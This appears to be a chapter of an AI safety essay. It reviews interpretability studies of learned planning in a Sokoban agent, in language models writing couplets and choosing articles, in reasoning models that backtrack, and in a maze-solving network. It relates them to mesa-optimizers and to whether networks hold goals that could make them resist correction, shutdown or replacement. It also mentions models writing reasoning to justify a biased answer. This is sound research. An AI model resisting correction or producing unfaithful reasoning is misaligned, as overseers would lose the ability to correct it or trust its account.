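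Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. "Model-free" means that the agent has no built-in program for predicting the results of its moves, and training does not explicitly teach it to predict them. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, lost 1 for taking a box off a target, and received a small penalty for every step. Training made actions that led to more reward more likely. These rewards only reflect what happened when the agent acted, so if the network compares alternatives internally, it must have learned to do so from the rewards.

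The network is called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory consists of grids called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. Most later studies use a version with three layers of 32 channels each. A layer updates the number at a square by combining numbers from that square and its eight neighbours, using a small table of weights called a kernel. It applies the same kernels everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move. Unlike Leela's network, which starts afresh in every position, it keeps its memory between moves, so it can continue a computation over many moves.

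After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. Guez and colleagues also tested networks whose structure imitates a planning algorithm. One built to simulate possible futures solved 84%, and one built like a search tree solved 57%. They made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The extra time let the DRC solve about 5% more medium-difficulty levels but did not help a simpler recurrent network whose memory was not arranged as a grid.

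Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach, counting the DRC as planning because it generalised to new levels, learned from relatively little data and benefited from extra time. A sufficiently elaborate set of heuristics might do all of this, so their results did not establish what the network was computing.

### Reading the plan from the network's memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This is close to the definition of planning used for the chess network.

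The researchers looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value can be "never" if the event won't happen. Drawn as arrows on the board, these directions form routes for the agent and the boxes.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to read these facts from the network's memory. They measured accuracy with an F1 score from 0 to 1, averaged over the possible answers so that a probe could not score well by always predicting "never". Bush's summary, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, reports scores above 0.8 for the agent's steps and above 0.86 for the boxes. Probes given the raw board scored only 0.2 and 0.25. The smallest probes had 160 parameters and read the memory at only one square, so they could not have computed a route across the board. The network must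 have brought information from the rest of the board to that square.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and used similar probes on difficult levels. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. Half of the levels in the easiest training set can be solved in 30 steps or fewer. Researchers found little look-ahead beyond the seventh move in Leela, but a chess player also has to allow for an opponent's replies, and nothing in Sokoban moves unless the player moves it.

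These results meet the first criterion. The evidence for the second, that the network evaluates its plans, came mostly from watching plans change. In one level, the shortest route for a box runs through a corridor, but once the box is in the corridor, the agent can't get behind it to push it the rest of the way. The network's plan first used this route, then changed to a longer one that worked. In another level, the plan sent two boxes to the same target before one of them switched to a different target. Bush and colleagues also saw coherent plans form on boards unlike those in training, including one with six boxes and one with no agent. The researchers picked these examples, but they are hard to explain as memorized solutions.

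### Pacing and extra computation

Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers. Over those runs, the probes predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. The extra runs would not obviously help a network that simply recalled a stored solution. However, many simple rules that pass information between neighbouring squares would also need time to settle, so the improvement alone does not show that the network is searching.

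Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that extra time mainly prevents hasty mistakes. They looked at levels that the agent solved when it first waited six steps but failed when it didn't. In these levels, without the wait, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early, which could block the other boxes.

The agent also sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, although every step costs it reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that its purpose is to give the network more time to compute. Their evidence comes from several experiments:

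- Most of the circles begin in the first five steps of a level, before the agent has made many irreversible moves.
- On hard levels, the plan's F1 score is 51% when a circle begins, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the agent is not circling. It then rises by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60.
- Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removes about 75% of the early circles.
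- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps of standing still, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

New agents trained with the option to stand still, for a smaller penalty than moving, replaced many of their circling steps with waiting. The total number of steps spent circling or waiting stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training rewarded the delay itself.

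The evidence does not support the conclusion that the network represents its plan as unfinished. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a circle had an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. The agent may simply pace while no planned push is strong enough to determine its next move.

### Making the agent take the longer route

To test their third criterion, Bush and colleagues tried to change the agent's behaviour by changing its plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. The routes were for the agent in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. At squares on the short route, they added the vector that their probe associated with "never". They also added the vector for a direction at the start of the long route, but left the rest of that route unmarked, so the network had to work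 it out.

An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues added random vectors of similar size. They ran each test on 200 levels, which they made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

| Route and vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, vectors from trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
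| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, vectors from trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors for the agent's route succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely between sets. Some of them apparently disturbed the short route enough to make the agent take the other one. The trained and random vectors differed most clearly for box routes in the third layer, where the trained ones usually worked and the random ones hardly ever did.

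Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024 on standard difficult levels. When they changed the planned direction of a push at one square, the agent followed the change 49.3% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that did not obviously ruin the level. The agent tended to ignore changes that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

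Despite this, they concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. They had found no sign that it held several plans in memory at once or assigned a value to each. The levels on which it needed more thinking time also did not tend to be those on which a standard search program had to examine more positions. They had looked for search using probes and behaviour, while the next study examined the network's weights.

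### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes how the DRC's weights build a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 of the network's channels and classified 59 as *path channels*, which store future movements of the boxes or the agent. In a "box right" channel, a high number at a square means the agent will push a box right from that square. A researcher can therefore read much of the plan without a probe. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later steps. This lets the network store two plans for the same square, such as pushing one box right across it now and another box down across it later.

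The network builds routes from both ends. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets put high values in the path channels at neighboring squares, and other kernels extend these short pieces of route. In the "box right" channel, one kernel passes a high value one square to the right, where the box would be after the push, and another extends the route backwards from the target. A third kind passes the value from one direction's channel to another's, which makes the route turn. The kernels for going straight have larger weights than those for turning, so a route usually continues straight until something blocks it.

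Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a route from growing through them. The kernels that extend routes also carry these negative numbers back along a blocked route, erasing its last few steps so that another branch can grow. In one example, a route growing backwards from a target passed a fork, turned a corner and ran into a wall. The negative number at the wall weakened the route as far back as the fork, and the other branch then grew and connected with the box. Forcing the number at the wall to be positive made the network plan a route straight through the wall instead. In a larger test, the same change prevented the erasing in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones.

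Finally, the network must choose between routes competing for the same box. In the short-term channels, each direction's activation at a square reinforces itself and reduces the activations for the other directions, until the strongest direction suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

In one example, the agent can push a box to its target by two equally good routes, either down and then right or right and then down. At first, the numbers for "down" and "right" at the box's square are nearly the same, and both routes appear in the network's memory. The routes grow from the box and from the target while the two directions compete. By the end of the second game step, "down" has won at the box's square, and the route that begins with "right" fades.

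A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose both directions start at 0.5, the numbers must stay between 0 and 1, and each round of computation applies these rules:

new down = 1.5 × down − 0.5 × right

new right = 1.4 × right − 0.5 × down

After one round, "down" is still 0.5 but "right" has fallen to 0.45. After four rounds they are about 0.76 and 0.08, and after five, "right" is 0. The routes are equally good, and "down" ends up stronger only because it strengthens itself slightly more. The real network breaks the tie in the same way. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

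### How complete the explanation is

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether path channels store the plan by repeatedly erasing what the channels had carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute the channels' contents from the current board, but it could no longer build a plan over several steps. The share of medium-difficulty levels it solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels instead. There are more path channels than other channels, but erasing a random 37 path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

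They also trained four more networks from different random starting weights and labeled their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar kernels for extending routes. Most also showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. This shows that training reliably produces the same parts, although they did not repeat all of their interventions on the new networks.

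A further test used the explanation to repair a failure. The original network solves zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares, but on larger boards the numbers in the path channels fade before a route is complete. If the explanation is right, stronger kernels should let routes grow further. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve these levels up to 25 by 25 without further training. This result is better evidence for the explanation than a fit to behaviour the researchers had already seen.

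The explanation shows how the network finds a route for a box, but not how it decides when to leave one box and work on another. This is a large gap because much of the difficulty of Sokoban lies in the order of the pushes, since a box on its target can block the way for the next one. Small changes to the board that should not matter also sometimes change which plan the network chooses, and the researchers could not explain why. In one level from the 2024 study, the agent kept trying indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. Heuristics that nobody has identified may therefore play an important role in the agent's behavior.

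The study also bears on the doubt that gradual training can produce a network that searches. The winner-takes-all pattern appeared in this network within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps and then grew stronger. A network that can extend a route by only a few squares can already solve some easy levels, so each improvement was plausibly useful on its own.

### Whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer

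Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their work settles "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. These are trained models that choose actions by optimizing an objective of their own. The word "agentic" excludes transformers that solve regression problems internally. If they are right, premise O2 of the optimizer reply is true of at least one network.

The network contains something like f and U, the parts of the ideal agent's formula that predict and score outcomes. The extension kernels resemble f because they encode where a box will be after a push and which pushes a wall blocks. This is only part of a model of the game, but nobody trained the network to produce one. The numbers in the path channels take the place of U. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a Q function, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring. Targets raise these numbers along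 a route, obstacles lower them, and the network selects the direction with the higher number.

The comparison with U is the weaker of the two. In Taufeeque and colleagues' training setup, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a route of 13 pushes should score 0.6 less than one of 7, counting only the pushes. The path channels don't appear to contain such a score. The researchers built a level with two routes of these lengths and set the network's memory so that each was two squares short of complete. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network normally takes short routes because they need fewer rounds of computation to complete, and a completed route suppresses competing ones.

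Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a harmless difference between the network's learned values and its training reward. It could also mean that the network has no internal ranking of successful routes. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an objective represented within the system. The goal of connecting a box to a target arguably meets this requirement, because the numbers that start at the targets guide the whole process. The preference for short routes does not, because it comes from how the process runs. The agent reliably takes short routes, but the network contains no score that favours them.

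The bias towards "down" is also unrelated to outcomes. It does no harm when two routes are equally good, since an ideal agent can break a tie in any way. But the bias is built into the weights, so it presumably also acts when one route is slightly better. In the test with unequal routes, the longer one won because it reached the target with a higher activation after growing in a straight line, an advantage that came from the kernels rather than the reward.

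Target positions differ between levels, so the same kernels can direct a box to many different squares. This is a limited version of the replaceable goal that Wentworth described. But the kernels respond to the targets of this one game, and nobody has shown that the network could use its route-finding for a different aim, such as keeping every box away from the targets.

The network learned its planning algorithm in training, but its architecture made that algorithm easy to learn. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, and each kernel passes information to neighbouring squares, just as a push moves a box to a neighbouring square. Bush acknowledges in the summary that this makes the agent especially well suited to learning to plan in Sokoban. The 2024 study also found readable plans in a network without memory between steps, and Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning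 in a network of that type, but those networks also process the board as a grid. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Training on rewards alone produced a network that predicts where pushes lead, holds competing routes in its memory and discards those that fail. This meets the definition of search used here, at least for the routes of a single box. The later study found the competing plans in memory at the same time, which answers one of the reasons for the earlier conclusion that the network does not search. But the 2024 study defined search as choosing the plan with the highest predicted value, and nobody has shown that the network assigns values to complete plans. In the example with two equal routes, the network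 chose a direction for the box before it finished extending them.

The network is therefore a better example of learned search than of a learned objective. Its route-finding is strong evidence against the strong form of the dissolution argument, but its search is limited to one task, which is about what the moderate form predicts.

### The agent's properties

The Sokoban agent represents future actions, and those representations cause its behaviour (properties 1 and 2). The evidence is stronger than for Leela because researchers can read the plan from individual channels, change it and explain much of how the weights produce it. The agent also compares alternative routes for a box (property 3), though researchers don't know whether it compares orders for moving the boxes. Its criterion for a good route is only partly separable from the machinery that finds one (property 4), because the target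 can move but the preference among routes is built into the kernels.

The network has properties 1 to 3 and a rough way of scoring routes, so it has what over-optimization requires. Over-optimization can do little harm in this game, because the training reward almost exactly measures getting boxes onto targets.

The agent's planning is not general. Its model includes the agent only as a piece on the board that must stand behind a box to push it (property 5), which is enough to plan a route to the next box. To reason about correction or successors, the agent would need a model in which someone could retrain or replace the network that makes the plans. Training on Sokoban does not reward learning such a model.

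## Planning in language models

Leela and the Sokoban agent each play a single game, so neither could show planning that carries over between tasks or that takes into account the people who train the network. Developers train language models on text about almost everything, including AI systems and their overseers, so these models are a better place to look for general planning. So far, researchers have mostly looked for planning in small tasks where a later word constrains the words before it, such as completing a rhyming couplet.

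A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) per forward pass, and later passes can read activations that earlier passes computed. In the main phase of training, developers adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in a text. The training objective does not explicitly require the model to prepare for later tokens.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

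In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only when it needed one.

To check, they trained a second, more readable network to stand in for parts of Haiku. Each of its units, called a feature, tends to be active for a single concept, so they could trace which concepts had raised the probability of "rabbit". They traced it back to the newline character at the end of the first line. There, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

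Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the newline changed the middle of the line as well as its end. In one case Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison that had led up to the rabbit. The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the matching word 70% of the time. In the couplet about the carrot, adding features had no effect at any other token. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Their method may have missed some of these features, or Haiku may not always plan.

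Many of the added words did not rhyme. After a first line that ended in "Claude", adding "green" produced a line about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". The Sokoban agent tended to ignore an imposed push that would have left a box stuck, but Haiku usually ended its line with the added word even when that word was unsuitable. The researchers' intervention may have been strong enough to override any check, so this result is not decisive, but it gives no sign that Haiku tests a planned word against the rhyme once the plan is in place.

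### What counts as a plan

For the couplet, the first three of the five properties amount to three claims about the word "rabbit". The first is that researchers can decode it from the model's activations before the model writes it. The second is that this early representation shapes the words leading up to it. The third is that the model compared "rabbit" with other candidates by how well each would serve some aim.

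Being able to decode a model's future outputs from its activations is only weak evidence that it plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its future outputs, but the task requires no plan. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that activations in two models predicted nearby future tokens much better than distant ones, and that the predictions improved as the context grew. It interprets the improvement as the models increasingly following a plan, but the predictions could also have improved because the text became more predictable.

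Hanna and Ameisen therefore require two causal effects. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word later. In *backward planning*, the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for it. Haiku's "rabbit" features had both effects.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

The simplest test of backward planning requires a model to plan one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model must choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen gave such prompts to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but only the largest also exceeded 80% for "an". The two smallest always predicted "a".

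In the larger models, features representing "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. When Hanna and Ameisen set these kinds of features to zero in examples the models had got right, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in examples the models had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose sharply. Neither change had much effect on "a", which a model can write by default. The interventions also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these have a weaker version of the same mechanism. They can make errors even when they know the answer. In a similar task, models could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

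In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 much smaller open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on questions whose answers were nouns such as "elephant" or "whale". For each pair of nouns, they averaged a model's activations over questions that suggested each one, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. Adding this vector at a single token near the end of the question changed which noun the model gave. In all 23 models, it also changed how often the model wrote "a" or "an" before the noun.

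Most of this disagreement comes from what each study measured. Maar and colleagues tested whether an intervention could shift a model's choice of article, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model reliably chose the rarer article, "an", without intervention. Maar and colleagues also showed their models two worked examples, one with each article, and chose questions that small models could usually answer. In a small model, the noun's influence on the article could be too weak to overcome the model's tendency to write "a". However, Hanna and Ameisen seldom found active planning features in their two smallest models, so some disagreement remains about models of around a billion parameters.

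### Does the middle of the line prepare the rhyme?

To write a couplet, a model has to prepare further ahead. Maar and colleagues used 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, keeping 20 per sound for testing. They steered models from one rhyme sound to another by changing the activations at one token, usually the last word of the first line. Most models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering.

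To test whether the middle of the line prepared for the rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word of the second. For example, a model would get "And stood for years, enduring every" with no sign that it came from a poem. If the original line had prepared for "trick", the remaining words should make "trick" or a word that rhymes with it more likely. Every model completed such lines with the intended rhyme more often than chance. When the lines had been written under steering, the models completed them with the new rhyme about as often.

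Topic could explain part of this. A first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about stars and lamps, which makes "light" a likely ending even if the model never planned it. The steering results make topic less likely to be the full explanation, because the target rhyme changes while the first line stays the same. But the steering vectors came from average activations over whole sets of lines, so they may encode some information about topic as well as sound.

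Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about planning in Qwen-3. Given 985 first lines, the 14-billion-parameter model produced a rhyming second line about 60% of the time. Its internal computation looked like improvisation, with little planning at the start of the second line. When features indicating that the line was nearly over became active, attention heads retrieved the sound to match from the end of the first line.

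Steering the rhyme features changed the final sound in about 40% of cases in the larger models. It also changed the words in the middle of the line, so Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the new middle suited the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then steered the model towards the new rhyme again. The model produced that rhyme equally often after either line, which means the new middle suited it no better than the original did.

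The researchers did find some short-range preparation. A feature for "night" was sometimes active just before the model wrote "in the night". When they added such features while models continued a children's story, larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the feature's word. Few attempts produced coherent text that both prepared for the word and included it, and the results depended heavily on how strongly the researchers added the feature.

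### Where the rhyme is stored and where it is used

Changing the last word's activations is an ambiguous test, because it may change either a plan or the model's record of how the first line ended. A model that planned nothing could still rhyme with the altered word by attending to it at the end of the second line. A causal effect at the newline is more informative, because the newline has no sound of its own to rhyme with.

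Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what probes can decode at the newline with what the model uses there. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In ordinary text, their probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline, probes at the newline did far better. These probes were also more accurate than probes on the first word of the second line, clearly so in the largest model of each family.

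Ma and Rui then ran a model on two first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "doom" and "dread", and patched activations from one run into the other. The table shows how often the completion switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at one token.

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
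| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B (27 billion parameters) used the rhyme information at the newline. In the other 13, patching there had little effect, even where a probe could read the rhyme.

In Gemma-3-27B, the effect moved from the last word to the newline around layer 30. Patching five attention heads along the path between the two tokens switched the rhyme in 57% of completions, while replacing everything at the newline in the best single layer switched it in 63%. These figures come from only five pairs of first lines, with 20 completions each, and the true rate for the best layer could plausibly be between 48% and 78%.

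Even this result is weaker than the one for Haiku. The five heads may only copy a sound to a position where it is easier to use, whereas Haiku had features for particular words at the newline and used them to build the line. Ma and Rui did not test whether the middle of the line changed to fit the new rhyme.

Size alone does not explain which models use the newline. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the newline in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, but none in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Within the Gemma3 family, though, the effect appears only in the largest model. Something about architecture or training must matter too, and nobody has identified it.

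Both studies included Qwen3 models, so their disagreement over backward planning seems to come mostly from their different criteria. Maar and colleagues compared a line's pull towards its rhyme with chance. Hanna and Ameisen compared the steered line with the original, which is a harder test. They also selected the features to intervene on with an automatic rule that missed some relevant ones, so a weak intervention may have contributed to their negative result. Together, the results suggest that many models lean towards a rhyme as they write, but that few choose a word in advance and write the line to reach it.

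### Preparation or by-product

Information about later words might also be a by-product of predicting the present one. Wu, Morris and Levine distinguish two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). In *pre-caching*, a model computes something because it will help with a later token, even though it is useless for the present one. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, the model computes only what helps with the present token, and the result happens to be useful in later forward passes.

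Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because the error at a later token depends on activations at earlier ones. Training therefore adjusts the earlier computation partly to reduce later errors. Wu and colleagues blocked this influence and called the result *myopic* training. It aims for weights θ̃ that satisfy

θ̃ ∈ argmin over θ of Σ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

where ℓᵢ is the error at position i. The weights θ̃ compute everything at earlier positions and stay fixed, while only the weights θ used at position i itself can vary. No position can therefore sacrifice accuracy to help a later one. If myopic training does much worse than ordinary training, pre-caching must be valuable.

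The first test was an artificial task in which each input is a random number x. The model usually has to repeat the current number, but with probability p it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to compute each one as its number arrives. At p = 0.01, any given sine has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed. The ordinary network learned to store the sines anyway, with a scaled error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

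The result was different for natural language. GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, reached an error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the ordinary model gave the correct token about 13% more probability on average (e^0.12 ≈ 1.13). A version that could not use earlier tokens at all had an error of 5.33. The myopic model therefore got nearly all the benefit of earlier computation without any preparation for future tokens. In a further experiment on models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

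Breadcrumbs can fully explain the choice between "a" and "an", because a representation of "accountant" helps predict the next token. The representation of "rabbit" at the newline is harder to explain this way, because it does little to help predict "His". A direct test would be to train a myopic model that can write couplets, then look for planned words at the newline.

Even a by-product can cause later words, so the breadcrumbs explanation does not show that the rhyme features have no effect. The explanation matters more for premise O2, which is about what training tends to produce. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on existing text creates little pressure to plan. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", so the model never has to finish a sentence that it began badly. A model that learns from rewards for its own output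 has to continue from its mistakes, as the Sokoban agent did when it pushed a box into a corner.

### Two candidates without a comparison

The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active in Haiku at the same time, and suppressing one led the model to use the other. Of the results in the rhyme studies, this comes closest to showing search. But simple associations could explain how strongly each feature was active. "Rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and is also associated with carrots, while "habit" only rhymes. The model could therefore choose "rabbit" by adding up associations and taking the word with the highest total, without predicting a line that would end in it.

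To show that a model compares plans, researchers would need cases where the word with the strongest associations leads to a poor line. They could fix the opening words of the second line so that "rabbit" is hard to reach grammatically, then check whether the "habit" features grow stronger before the model writes anything more. None of these studies ran such a test. They examined whether a chosen word has effects, and they provide little evidence about how the model chose it.

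### Search in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. They propose solutions, check them and often go back to try again. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) treats this as movement through a set of states. The model ordinarily moves from one state to the next, but when it backtracks, it returns to an earlier state and continues differently, as a tree search does when it abandons a branch.

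A model's written reasoning can make it seem to consider more options than it does. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. In 84–89% of attempts, a model proposed only one distinct answer, but repeated it about five to nine times on average. Most of the time that a model seemed to be reconsidering, it was therefore rechecking the same answer. The count omits alternatives that appear between proposals, where a model may try several methods before it reaches an answer.

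They also looked for what makes a model stop. After each proposal, they had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then computed the average difference in activations between high and low ratings. In Qwen 3 32B, subtracting this vector raised the probability of a next word like "Wait" by 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered the probability by 22 points. When they added the vector continuously, starting at a proposal partway through the reasoning, the three models made about four fewer further proposals on average and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

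This resembles a stopping rule:

stop at the first answer aₜ for which c(aₜ) ≥ τ

where c is the model's internal confidence in an answer and τ is a threshold. Such a rule evaluates candidates one at a time and need not compare them. It is also too simple as a description of these models, since within an attempt their stated confidence was only modestly correlated with whether they stopped.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found another influence on backtracking. They studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to reason. Adding a vector computed from the original Llama's activations caused backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the original. Training had apparently connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. The vector was also active in many places where no backtracking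 followed, and they suggest it may be one of several heuristics that together trigger backtracking.

A reasoning model could be searching even if each forward pass only applies learned rules to the text so far, so a defender of the dissolution argument cannot infer from the individual passes that the model never searches. Every search program consists of steps that do not search, such as adding two numbers or copying a value. The program is a search because its steps together generate candidates, evaluate them and select one. Premise O1 of the optimizer reply also concerns how a system chooses, and a reasoning model chooses through many forward passes and the text that connects them.

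Search written out within a single chain of thought should count as learned search, provided that it determines the answer. The proposals, the checks and the decision to go back all come from the trained weights, while the program that runs the model only adds each new token to the text and runs the network again. The search is partly external when developers sample a hundred answers and use a separate program to pick the best, as it is in Leela, where programmers added the tree search.

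That condition often fails. Maar and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer and the models wrote reasoning to justify it. In such cases the choice comes first and the written comparison doesn't influence it. Cheng and colleagues' result also suggests that many repeated checks don't improve the answer, since removing several of them barely affected accuracy. Researchers could test whether a written search is genuine by altering the model's evaluation of one option in the text and seeing whether its choice changes accordingly.

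How a model learns to backtrack affects whether its search is useful. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on Sudoku and CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on detailed examples of backtracking could tie a model to the search strategy in the examples and make it needlessly wordy. Reinforcement learning then helped models that could backtrack find new, more efficient strategies. This fits the view that rewards for results create more pressure to search well than imitation does.

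Some models do this kind of reasoning in their activations instead of in text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which multiple-choice answer one such model favoured at each internal step. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps in a row, then switched to another for at least three and finished with it. In 72% of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option whose wording most resembled the question. Cases with a reversal had 34% higher accuracy, which the paper attributes to the model revising its answer. The comparison alone cannot show this, because questions with a tempting wrong option may differ in other ways. The leading answer could also change because evidence accumulated, without the model returning to an earlier point in a search.

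### Which properties language models have

Some language models represent future words, and these representations affect both those words and the words leading up to them (properties 1 and 2). The evidence is strongest for Haiku's couplets and for the choice between "a" and "an" in Qwen-3 14B. The plans studied are shorter than the Sokoban agent's, and researchers understand much less about how the models form them.

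No experiment has shown a model comparing alternatives (property 3) within a forward pass. In written reasoning, a model can state several options and choose between them, but much of what looks like this is repeated checking. None of these experiments identifies a separable objective (property 4). The confidence vector affects when a model stops working on a problem, but not its criterion for a good answer.

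The planning found inside the models is also narrow (property 5). In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads carry much of the information about a planned rhyme but contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning abilities piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different tasks. This is what the moderate form of the dissolution argument predicts. Written reasoning is not limited to particular subjects in this way. A model can write about its overseers, its own shutdown or the model that will replace it as easily as about a Sudoku. Experiments on rhymes and articles cannot show whether it would evaluate such options by a stable goal of its own.

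## Whether networks represent goals separately from means

A network can plan without having a separable objective, which is a goal that someone could replace without changing the network's skills. For example, the Sokoban agent's preference for short routes is built into the way it plans. Trust in successors and systematic resistance to correction both seem to require a separable objective, so it matters whether training produces one.

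Researchers can look for a separable objective by changing something inside a network and checking whether it competently pursues a new goal. This tests for a separable objective only if the edit changes the network's goal, and an edit can also redirect a network by changing its beliefs. Someone walking to a café will turn towards the library if they decide to read instead, but also if they hear that the café has moved into the library. In the formula argmax over a of U(f(s, a)), the decision to read changes the utility function U, while the news about the café changes the world model f.

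### A maze network drawn to cheese and to a corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) describes an early attempt to find a goal inside a network. The network takes a picture of a maze as input and chooses which way to step. It was trained with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

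Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers could predict which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy from three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork. Its choice therefore depends partly on the layout of the maze.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels (out of 128) with high values at the cheese's location. Replacing the activations in these channels with activations from a maze where the cheese lay somewhere else changed the network's most likely step at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese lay in the same place in both mazes, the step changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location. The difference was less clear when the changes in the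 network's action probabilities were averaged over every open square (1.26% with the cheese somewhere else, 0.88% with it in the same place).

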